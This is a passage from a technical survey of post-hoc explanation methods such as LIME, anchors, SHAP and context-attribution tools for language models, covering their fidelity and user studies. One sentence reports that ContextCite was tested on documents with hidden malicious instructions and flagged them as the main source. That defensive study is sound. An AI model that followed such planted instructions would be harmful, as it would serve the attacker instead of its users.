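A more direct way to find out where a LIME explanation applies is to test it on other inputs. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, take an existing explanation e of an input x₀ and look for the largest box around x₀ in which it remains accurate. They define the fidelity at another input x as

1 − |g(x) − e(x)|

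where g is the opaque model. The box extends a distance w from x₀ in every direction, and the fidelity must be at least a chosen θ, such as 0.75, everywhere inside it.

The Ecertify algorithm tests a series of boxes, calling the model on up to Q inputs in each. If all of them meet the fidelity limit, it tries a larger box, skipping the part it has already tested. If one fails, it tries a smaller box. The simplest version picks inputs at random. Another version concentrates on the neighbourhoods where fidelity has been lowest, which works better when there are thousands of dimensions.

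Random testing can miss a bad spot, so the certificate is a matter of probability. Let F be the share of the tested region where the fidelity is within ε of its worst value. With random inputs, the chance of missing all of these places is at most

exp(−Q · F)

If failures make up 1% of the region, the probability that 1,000 calls miss them all is at most 0.00005. If they make up 0.01%, the bound rises to 0.90, which gives little assurance. F is also unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities. But a sample that missed a small area of failures would make that estimate misleading too.

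Trust regions shrink as the number of features grows. In a synthetic test, the model's output near x₀ rose by 1 for each unit increase in any feature, and the explanation gave each feature a weight of 0.75. The error is therefore 0.25 per unit for each feature, which adds up to 0.25 · d · w at the corner of the box for d features. For θ = 0.75, the largest valid w is 1/d, or 0.1 for 10 features and 0.0001 for 10,000. The algorithm found widths close to these values. The box for 10 features fills only about one part in 10¹³ of the region where the model has that slope, so the auditing problem arises here too.

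Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP, another method that assigns weights to features, and found that LIME usually had wider trust regions. SHAP's explanations typically match the model exactly at x₀ but lose accuracy sooner. In one case, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at x₀ and stayed above 0.75 over a larger area than SHAP's did. In another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at x₀, so LIME had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

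The researchers used trust regions to test reuse on HELOC, a data set on credit applicants with 23 columns. They explained and certified rows until the regions covered the rest. This required explaining about a tenth of the rows, and used 80% fewer calls than explaining every row with LIME at 5,000 calls each. The result is good evidence that one LIME model can serve many similar inputs, as Ras and colleagues propose, once someone has measured where it applies.

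However, Dhurandhar and colleagues counted a row as covered if the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell within the box. Many covered rows could therefore lie outside the region the algorithm certified. A separate check supports reusing the explanation for these rows, because their actual fidelities mostly met the limit. New LIME explanations of covered rows resembled the certified one only somewhat more than explanations of random rows outside the region did, sharing 85% of the top five features compared with 77%.

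Knowing a fact about the model can replace some of the testing. Suppose the developer guarantees that the output never changes by more than l per unit of distance. If the explanation is exact at x₀ and its list of weights has length ‖α‖, its fidelity is at least θ at every input within a distance of

(1 − θ)/(‖α‖ + l)

For θ = 0.75, ‖α‖ = 1 and l = 1.5, the distance is 0.1. This guarantee requires no calls and has no exceptions.

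### Regional explanations

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME gives weight to features that are irrelevant for the input in question. In their example, a model uses one formula when the sixth column is negative and another when it is positive:

f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₆ > 0

For a row with a negative x₆, the model ignores x₃ and x₄, but LIME's altered rows often have a positive x₆, so both columns affect the surrogate. If the table has six independent columns and the median of x₆ is 0, then at LIME's default kernel width about 48% of the weight falls on altered rows with a positive x₆, where the model uses a different formula. LIME would then give x₃ nearly half the coefficient it would have if the model always used a₃x₃. A narrower kernel would reduce this error but bring back the noise and shrinkage described above.

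R-LOCO bases its explanations on groups of rows. It trains one predictor on all the columns and then one more for each column, with that column left out, so a table with twelve columns needs thirteen predictors. For each row, it records how much worse the prediction becomes when each column is missing. It then groups rows for which the same columns matter and gives every row in a group the group's average importances. A new row gets the explanation of the closest group.

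Under certain conditions, estimates of the average importance within a fixed group approach the true values as the data grow, and researchers can compute confidence intervals for them. These standard statistical guarantees do not ensure that the groups are well chosen or that a new row has been assigned to the right group.

Unlike LIME, R-LOCO scores predictions against the true labels, so it shows which columns help to predict the outcome for a group of people. An existing opaque model may use different columns. R-LOCO's importances also have no direction, so a user would learn that income matters for a group of applicants but not whether a higher income helps.

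### Linear explanations with a bounded error

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) combine features of LIME and anchors. Their explanation is a linear formula w with at most k non-zero weights, and it must match the model exactly at the explained input:

w · x = f(x)

They call this condition anchoring, although it is unrelated to the anchors method. It removes the error at the explained input that Garreau and von Luxburg found in LIME. In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

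Such a formula defines a region containing all inputs z for which it gives the same value as for x. Like an anchor's region, it includes every input that shares x's values on the k chosen features, but it also includes any input where changes to those features cancel out. The relevance error is a quarter of the average squared difference between f(z) and f(x) over this region. For a classifier with the labels −1 and 1, it equals the share of inputs in the region that get a different label from x.

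Minimising the relevance error is extremely hard for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead, which is the average squared difference between w · z and f(z) over all altered inputs, also divided by four. They draw an altered input with h changed features with a probability proportional to e^(−c·h), where the user chooses c. A larger c keeps the altered inputs closer to the original. They then prove that

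relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k · fidelity error

Inside the region, w · z equals f(x), so the two errors measure the same difference there. An altered input keeps all k chosen features with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c))^k, so the region contains at least that share of the altered inputs. The average error inside the region is therefore at most the overall average divided by that share.

For 30 features and k = 5, the choice of c has these effects:

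| c | Average number of changed features | Largest ratio of relevance error to fidelity error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With a fidelity error of 0.02, at most 3.8% of the inputs in the region would get a different label if c = 2, and at most 64% if c = 0. A strong guarantee therefore requires altered inputs that stay close to the original. As with anchors, these are percentages of the altered inputs, not of real ones.

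The paper offers two ways to find the formula. One uses an exact solver, which can prove that its answer is the best for the sampled inputs, except on the largest problems. The other is a fast approximate method whose guarantee requires many more samples as c grows. Both are designed to control relevance error, and in tests on classification and regression, both had lower relevance errors than LIME. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error because its formula does not have to match the model at the explained input.

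## Other explainers that share the three features

Many other methods alter an input and measure how the output changes, so the three features could describe a much wider family than LIME, anchors and STREAK. Ras and colleagues discuss SHAP, the best-known other candidate, right after their list.

### Which methods have which features

SHAP gives each part of an input its Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's output across every order in which the parts can be revealed. On the toy photograph, the head adds 0.65 when it comes first, 0.70 after the body alone, 0.50 after the grass alone and 0.15 when it comes last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average is 0.467. The body gets 0.317 and the grass 0.117. Before rounding, the three values add up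 to 0.90, the difference between the model's outputs for the whole photograph and the empty one.

Thirty parts have far too many orders to try. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the same values with a procedure much like LIME's. It draws masks, calls the model and fits a weighted linear formula. A mask that shows s of d parts gets the weight

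(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from d. The empty and complete inputs get unlimited weight, so the surrogate must match the model on both.

KernelSHAP has all three features when its parts are superpixels or words, but it is local only in the sense that it explains one input. LIME's kernel gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives a picture with only one part visible the same weight as a picture with only one part hidden. If the picture has 30 parts, each of these gets about 40 million times as much weight as a picture with 15 parts visible.

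The name SHAP also covers algorithms that work differently. In *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) class LIME and anchors as methods for any model, but SHAP as specific to one kind of model. The version of SHAP they cite is for tree ensembles and computes Shapley values from the trees' internal structure.

Occlusion maps are older and simpler. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey square across an image and recorded how far the prediction fell at each position. Moving a 50-pixel square 10 pixels at a time across an image of 300 by 200 pixels takes 416 calls to the model. The square's positions don't depend on what the picture shows, so the hidden regions aren't meaningful parts, but they would be if the method hid one superpixel at a time.

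Ras and colleagues point out that occlusion maps miss features that matter only in combination, because they hide one region at a time. Representation erasure, a related method for text, can search for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the model's decision. Such a set is roughly the reverse of an anchor. On the toy photograph, the anchor is the head alone, while the smallest deletions that change the label remove the head and either the body or the grass.

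RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), hides many regions at once. It draws random seven-by-seven grids of cells, enlarges each grid into a soft-edged mask and runs the model on thousands of masked copies of the image. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. RISE calls the model and explains one image at a time, but its cells do not follow the outlines of objects.

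Gradient methods are local, but they can work without dividing the input into parts, and they require access to the model's internals. Integrated gradients runs the model repeatedly on altered inputs, typically at 20 to 300 points between a blank image and the original, but it also requires a gradient from each run.

Someone who can only call the model could estimate a gradient by changing one input number at a time. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that would take 150,528 calls, plus one for the original. Dividing the image into 30 parts reduces the total to 31. Explainers that rely on calls therefore use parts partly to reduce the number of calls and partly to make explanations readable.

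A decision tree that imitates a whole model lacks local scope, and once trained it can explain a prediction without calling the model again. Mitros and Mac Namee describe a similar method called BETA, which covers the model's behaviour with a compact set of rules. BETA penalises overlap between rules, whereas anchors computed separately have no such penalty.

| Method | Meaningful parts | Works from calls alone | Explains one input |
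|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, anchors, STREAK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KernelSHAP on superpixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | No | Yes | Yes |
| RISE | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients, integrated gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Decision tree for the whole model | Not required | Yes | No |

KernelSHAP and occlusion by superpixel also share the three features. The family defined by these features therefore differs from the category in which Ras and colleagues place LIME, anchors and STREAK. They define local approximation as learning a simple model that imitates the network on a small subset of inputs, and they class occlusion separately because its purpose is to produce a heatmap. STREAK learns no such model, so by that definition it is closer to occlusion than to LIME.

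### Three more exact frameworks

*bLIMEy* splits a LIME-like explainer into three modules that build the interpretable representation, sample altered inputs and generate the explanation. Knab and colleagues use a similar division with a fourth step, presenting the result, and record which steps each LIME variant changes. If an explainer is modular, a fault in one module should persist when someone improves another. For example, better sampling cannot repair a superpixel that merges two objects. This modular description fits LIME better than anchors or STREAK, in which sampling and explanation are hard to separate because each choice of input depends on earlier outputs.

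*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes 26 methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which model output to study and how to summarise the effects. The framework covers both global and local methods. Under this framework, two explainers can disagree even if they remove features in the same way and study the same output, because they summarise the effects differently. For the toy photograph, for example, one set of eight outputs gives four explanations.

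| Summary | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's weights, all masks counted equally | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Average output when the part is visible, as in RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Drop when only that part is hidden, as in occlusion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Each RISE-style score equals the model's average output, 0.54, plus half of the part's LIME weight. The scores therefore rank the parts in the same order as LIME, but a part with no effect would score 0.54 instead of zero. Occlusion ranks the body above the head, as LIME does with a narrow kernel. All four methods hide parts, call the model and explain one photograph, so the three features give no reason to expect different answers.

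Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat eight methods as local function approximation. Each finds the simple function g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

where x is the input, ξ is a random alteration of it and ℓ measures the mismatch between g and the opaque model f. The methods differ in how they draw ξ and in whether ℓ compares outputs or gradients. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion belong to the same class as gradient methods on this account, although the three-feature list separates them. This helps to explain why Garreau and Mardaoui could approximate LIME's weights with integrated gradients.

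The framework also leads to a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no explanation fits best in every neighbourhood. For the toy photograph, a linear surrogate with occlusion's weights and an intercept of 0.40 matches the model exactly on the whole picture and on all three pictures with one part hidden. When only the body is visible, the surrogate predicts 0.75, but the model gives 0.20. Han and colleagues advise choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model had the same form as the surrogate.

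KernelSHAP shows that the choice of neighbourhood matters for longer inputs. Butler and colleagues cite earlier tests in which SHAP values predicted a model's outputs on masked inputs with an R² below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. This is probably because KernelSHAP gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete inputs, while random test masks usually hide about half the parts. The toy photograph has only three parts, so this difference is small, and the Shapley values have an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for LIME's weights.

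LIME, anchors and STREAK fit the three frameworks as follows. Some of these placements extend the frameworks to methods they were not designed for.

| Framework and component | LIME | Anchors | STREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| bLIMEy: sampling | Random masks | Random inputs that satisfy a candidate rule | The set chosen so far plus one new part |
| bLIMEy: generation | Regression | Rule search | Selection by threshold |
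| Removal: output studied | Probability of a class | Whether the label stays the same | Probability of a label |
| Removal: summary | Weights that add up | A rule that is enough for the label | A high-scoring set |
| Function approximation: surrogate | Linear formula | Constant label | None |
| Function approximation: neighbourhood | Masks weighted by closeness | Inputs that satisfy the rule | None |

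Anchors fits the function approximation framework only loosely, because it searches for the neighbourhood instead of taking it as given. STREAK does not fit at all, because it searches for a high output rather than approximating the model. Of the three frameworks, the removal-based one most easily covers all three methods.

### ContextCite and the sentences behind an answer

People often give a language model documents along with a question, and may want to know which passages led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues call this problem context attribution in *ContextCite* (2024). It differs from finding passages that support the answer, because a sentence the model misreads can lead to an answer without supporting it.

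ContextCite adapts LIME to this task:

1. Divide the documents into sentences.
2. Draw masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2, and delete the hidden sentences.
3. For each mask, run the model to find the probability p it would now give to its original answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
5. Fit a linear formula with Lasso, and report its weights.

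Each run in step 3 scores a fixed answer rather than generating a new one. ContextCite also has no kernel, so an input with half its sentences missing counts as much as a nearly complete one.

Fitting LIME's linear surrogate to log-odds instead of probabilities prevents it from predicting probabilities above 1. On the toy photograph, the surrogate has an R² of 0.91 for log-odds, compared with 0.84 for probabilities. Its prediction for the whole photograph, converted back to a probability, is 0.96 instead of 1.04. But it still predicts only 0.58 for the body and the grass together, where the model gives 0.80, because the parts still interact.

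ContextCite uses 32 to 256 calls. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. An ordinary regression on 98 sentences would need at least 99 calls to determine its weights and intercept. Lasso can work with fewer because most of the weights are close to zero, and identifying two sentences out of 98 takes only 12.2 bits of information.

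ContextCite, using 32 calls, matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three data sets and two models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well each method's scores ranked the effects of random deletions. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is easier than tracing an ordinary sentence, because instructions that take over an answer have an unusually strong effect on it.

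### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out is the language-model version of occlusion. It measures how much the answer's log-probability drops when one source is removed, and needs one model call per source plus one for the full context. Its results can differ greatly from ContextCite's when the context contains repeated information. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. ContextCite's masks hide the other copy half the time, so each sentence gets about half of the total effect.

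*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out in several ways. It reuses stored computations for the text before the deleted passage, which made the calculation about 1.6 times faster. It also removes whole paragraphs first, then examines individual sentences only in the most influential paragraphs. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs would take 32 calls instead of 101, and 21 of the 32 would use a much shorter text. The score for removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But two paragraphs that state the same fact could both score near zero, and the method could then skip their sentences.

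The largest savings come from replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation for a 1-billion-parameter model was 0.88. This evidence supports substitution within one family of models, but not between unrelated models. RoPE-LIME explains a closed model through a smaller open one, but lacks this kind of evidence. A user can also shortlist sentences with the small model and then call the large model on those.

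Combining these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings, and the resulting rankings were closer to the large model's exact scores than those of earlier methods. The faster versions lost less agreement with human labels than with the large model's scores, so testing against human labels alone would have understated the loss of fidelity.

Shapley values are another option when there are few sources. Ten retrieved documents have 1,024 subsets, few enough to compute exact values for a short answer. For longer lists, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) fixes the number of model calls and estimates the values with KernelSHAP. To compare answers word by word, it makes the model continue from the original answer's earlier words even when some documents are missing. Otherwise, a change in the first word could alter everything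 after it.

### What more access or more calls can add

ContextCite's linear formula cannot represent two passages that matter only together. SPEX, an earlier method for finding such interactions, needs about 20,000 model calls for an input with 100 parts. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX achieves similar fidelity with about a tenth as many. It relies on their finding that when a large group of parts interacts strongly in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. In their tests on sentiment and image captions, more than 80% of the relevant smaller groups were also among the strongest interactions.

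ProxySPEX's closer fit is consistent with ContextCite's good results, because a linear formula can rank sentences well without predicting the output for every combination of them. The ranking may be enough for someone looking for the source of a claim. Someone who wants to know what would happen if several passages were removed has more reason to make the extra calls.

Access to the model's internals can reduce the computation needed much further. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns how much weight to give each of the model's attention heads, the components that control how it draws on earlier words. Training took about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as 2,000 ContextCite explanations with 32 runs each. After that, an explanation took less than half the time of a single run and was about as accurate as a surrogate fitted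 with at least 32 runs. AT2 trains on the effects of deletions, but it needs attention weights that closed models do not provide.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that gradients can make the number of evaluations independent of the length of the prompt. Their method gives each passage a dial from 0 (fully visible) to 1 (hidden) by gradually reducing the attention it receives. It then measures how the output and its gradient change when all the dials move in random directions, and uses these measurements to estimate the effect of turning each dial fully to 1. For an error proportional to ε, the number of evaluations is at most a constant times

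√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This holds if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms in the expansion of its output shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even with gradients, unless the prompt has so few parts that removing each one separately takes fewer evaluations. The constant in their lower bound is only about 1/14,000, so the bound describes how the number of evaluations grows but not how many a real prompt needs.

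Liaw and colleagues ran their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They measured that passage's effect exactly and estimated the effects of the others with eight random directions per trial. The terms of the expansion shrank as the theory requires, and using gradients made the estimates less variable. They call the experiment "extremely minimal" and note that removing all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

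| Method | Model runs per explanation | Fidelity reported |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | At 32 runs, matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and similarity |
| AttriBoT | Up to one per source plus one, often on a smaller model | Correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model of 0.94 (8 billion) or 0.88 (1 billion) |
| ProxySPEX | Thousands | R² about 15% to 25% above a linear surrogate |
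| AT2 | Less than one, after 64,000 in training | Similar to a surrogate with at least 32 runs |

These figures use different measures, so they do not rank the methods against one another.

The number of calls matters even more for agents, which take many steps before producing a result. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an output to its sources in earlier turns of a conversation, then traces those sources to their own sources. This improved every measure of accuracy over a single round of attribution for all four models tested. With ContextCite as the scorer, each attribution took 64 runs over the conversation, so a trace with ten attributions would need 640. Attention weights took one run per attribution.

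### When the model returns only text

ContextCite and leave-one-out need the probability of a chosen answer, which many commercial APIs do not return. An explainer can instead generate a new answer for each altered prompt and compare the texts. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, do this for systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. They remove one entity or relation at a time and score its importance as

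1 − similarity(original answer, new answer)

Before removing anything, XGRAG merges entities that appear under several names, such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson". Otherwise, if one copy were removed, the other could compensate for it, as with repeated sentences.

Li and colleagues report a 14.81% improvement in F1 over RAG-Ex, which removes pieces of text instead. But they counted a part of the graph as relevant if its wording resembled the original answer. A part can resemble the answer without influencing it, so the improvement does not show that their explanations are more faithful to the model.

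*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer in advance on a model's prompts and responses, so that it needs no calls to the language model when it explains a response. The explainer learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences. An optional training step calls the language model on shortened prompts. Without that step, the explainer is never trained on responses to altered prompts, so it cannot distinguish a sentence that influenced the answer from one that is only about the same subject.

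## How the three methods are tested against each other

Nobody has an answer key for a real opaque model, so researchers test its explanations indirectly. The table lists four common kinds of test.

| Test | What researchers measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known features | The share of the features a simple model uses that the explanation names | The model must be simple enough to read |
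| Precision and coverage on new inputs | How often an explanation of one input correctly predicts the model's output on others, and for how many inputs it gives a prediction | Someone must decide which inputs the explanation applies to |
| Simulation by people | How well people predict the model's output after seeing explanations | Results also depend on the participants and the display |
| Insertion and deletion | How the model's output changes as parts appear or disappear in order of importance | The explanation must rank the parts, and the altered inputs are artificial |

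The paper that introduced each method measures what that method was built to do well. The LIME paper counts how many important features LIME finds, the anchors paper measures the precision of its rules, and the STREAK paper measures running time. Elenberg and colleagues judge the quality of STREAK's explanations only from example pictures.

### Features known to matter

For the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to classify 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative. They restricted both classifiers to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, found over 90% of these words on average for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision tree, because removing a single word often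 doesn't change the tree's prediction.

The result shows that LIME can find the right words when there are few of them, but not that it gives them weights of the right size or sign. When a network uses hundreds of words, each with a small effect, there is no short list for LIME to recover.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who distrust a random quarter of the features. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated LIME user subtracted the weights of the distrusted words and rejected the prediction if this changed the surrogate's prediction. LIME identified trustworthy predictions better than every alternative. But simulated users of the greedy and random explanations followed a cruder rule, rejecting a prediction if its explanation contained any distrusted word. Ten random words would include at least one distrusted word about 94% of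 the time, so these two comparisons are biased towards LIME.

### Spotting a bad model

In the LIME paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

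After participants saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no control group that judged the classifier twice without explanations, and no good classifier for comparison. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would also have lowered trust. The rise in mentions of snow is stronger evidence that the explanations helped, because the classifier's actual fault was its reliance on snow.

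Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, also varied the quality of the model. In studies with 818 non-experts, they tested five ways of displaying explanations of loan decisions, including LIME and anchors. People who understood biased models better trusted them less, largely because they noticed the bias. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer, but also when they redesigned the display so that an equally biased model looked less biased. Such studies therefore test an explanation method together with the display of its results.

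Another LIME experiment measured the effect of explanations on accuracy, which avoids the question of trust. Ribeiro and colleagues used the earlier newsgroup classifier, whose accuracy fell from 94% on held-out posts to 57.3% on web pages about Christianity and atheism. Non-expert online workers read LIME explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers generalised much better to the web pages. The workers never saw those pages, and the result does not depend on any score for the explanations.

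### Precision and coverage on new inputs

The anchors paper tests whether an explanation of one input predicts the model's output on others. Ribeiro and colleagues explained rows from three tabular data sets and applied each explanation to separate test rows. Simulated users given an anchor made a prediction only when its rule applied to the test row.

LIME has no such boundary, so the researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user. A naive user applied every explanation to every row. A tuned user made a prediction only when LIME's formula gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers set so that precision matched that of anchors.

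| Data and model | Anchors: precision | Naive LIME: precision | Anchors: coverage | Tuned LIME: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
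| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Bad loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Bad loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Bad loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors came close to or exceeded their 95% precision target in every case. The test used real rows of data, so its result is more relevant to ordinary use than the much lower precision that Narodytska and colleagues found over all possible combinations of feature values.

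LIME had higher coverage in five cases and anchors in four, so neither method clearly won. However, the tuned LIME user is unrealistic, because a real user would not know where to set the thresholds. The researchers chose them by looking at the test data, and the values ranged from 67% to 91%.

The test scores each anchor separately, so it does not detect conflicts between anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues expected such conflicts to be rare. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports conflicting anchors for every data set and model it tested, usually fewer for more accurate models. A conflict between two anchors may still affect very few inputs.

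### The study with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's output on new inputs before and after seeing explanations. The model's tasks were predicting income, predicting re-arrest and answering questions about two pictures. The researchers told the students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Coverage here is the share of questions that students answered, and precision is the share of those answers that were right. The last column is the product of the two, which is roughly the share of all questions answered correctly.

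| Task and explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 44% |
| Income, one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 61% |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 43% |
| Income, two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 71% |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 54% |
| Re-arrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 | 53% |
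| Re-arrest, one from LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 54% |
| Re-arrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 24% |
| Re-arrest, two from LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 46% |
| Re-arrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 43% |
| First picture, none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 | 24% |
| First picture, one from LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 | 41% |
| First picture, one anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 | 30% |
| Second picture, none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 | 21% |
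| Second picture, one from LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 | 41% |
| Second picture, one anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 | 27% |

Students were faster with anchors in every comparison and usually more precise. With LIME, precision was lower than with no explanation, both on the first picture and on re-arrest after two explanations. The one weak result for anchors was on income, where precision fell to 87.4% after a second rule, slightly below LIME. Coverage rose by 19 points at the same time, so the students may have started to answer questions that neither rule covered.

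The last column, by contrast, shows that students with LIME answered more questions correctly in all six comparisons. They also made more mistakes. On the first picture, they got about 30% of all questions wrong, compared with 2% for students with anchors. Anchors are the better choice when a wrong prediction is much worse than none, but this study does not show that they give people a fuller understanding of the model.

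### Simulation tests that require an answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The task has two versions, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also distinguishes. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

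Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs in the forward task, since an explanation can reveal the answer for its own input. They measured each person's accuracy before and after adding explanations to the same examples. They also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. Participants had to answer every question, because an "I don't know" option favours methods whose explanations apply to few inputs.

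Thirty-two undergraduates predicted neural networks' outputs on film reviews and income data, giving 2,166 responses in total. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error.

| Grouping | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +1.7 (± 9.4) |
| Income data | +11.3 (± 8.8) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Forward simulation | +5.7 (± 9.1) | +0.9 (± 10.5) |
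| Counterfactual simulation | +5.3 (± 10.6) | +5.7 (± 7.9) |

LIME's gain on income data is the only statistically significant one here (p = 0.014), and it could still be due to chance. The study tested five methods on two kinds of data, and if no method worked, ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. LIME's lead over anchors on the income data is well within the margins of error. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either method, but it undermines the idea that anchors generally help people predict a model.

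One film review shows why an anchor can fail in this task. The model called the review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". In the altered version that word became "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for predicting the new output. For the same review, LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 in absolute value, which suggested that changing them would not matter, but the prediction flipped to negative.

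Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. LIME scored higher than anchors on film reviews (4.8 against 3.9) and income data (5.4 against 5.0), but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. This makes it hard to conclude much from the anchors paper's poll, in which 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

Computed scores may be an equally poor guide to which explanations help people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this with artificial explanations whose correctness the researchers controlled. More correct explanations did not always help participants predict the model, and participants' accuracy was near chance whether the explanations were 55% or 70% correct.

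### Insertion and deletion scores

Insertion and deletion scores can be calculated without participants. As in the tests on scanned pages, higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

The toy photograph shows that the two scores can favour different explanations. LIME with a wide kernel ranks the parts head, body, grass, while occlusion ranks them body, head, grass. The scores below are areas under the curve, with straight lines between the steps.

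| Ranking | Outputs as parts appear | Insertion | Outputs as parts disappear | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
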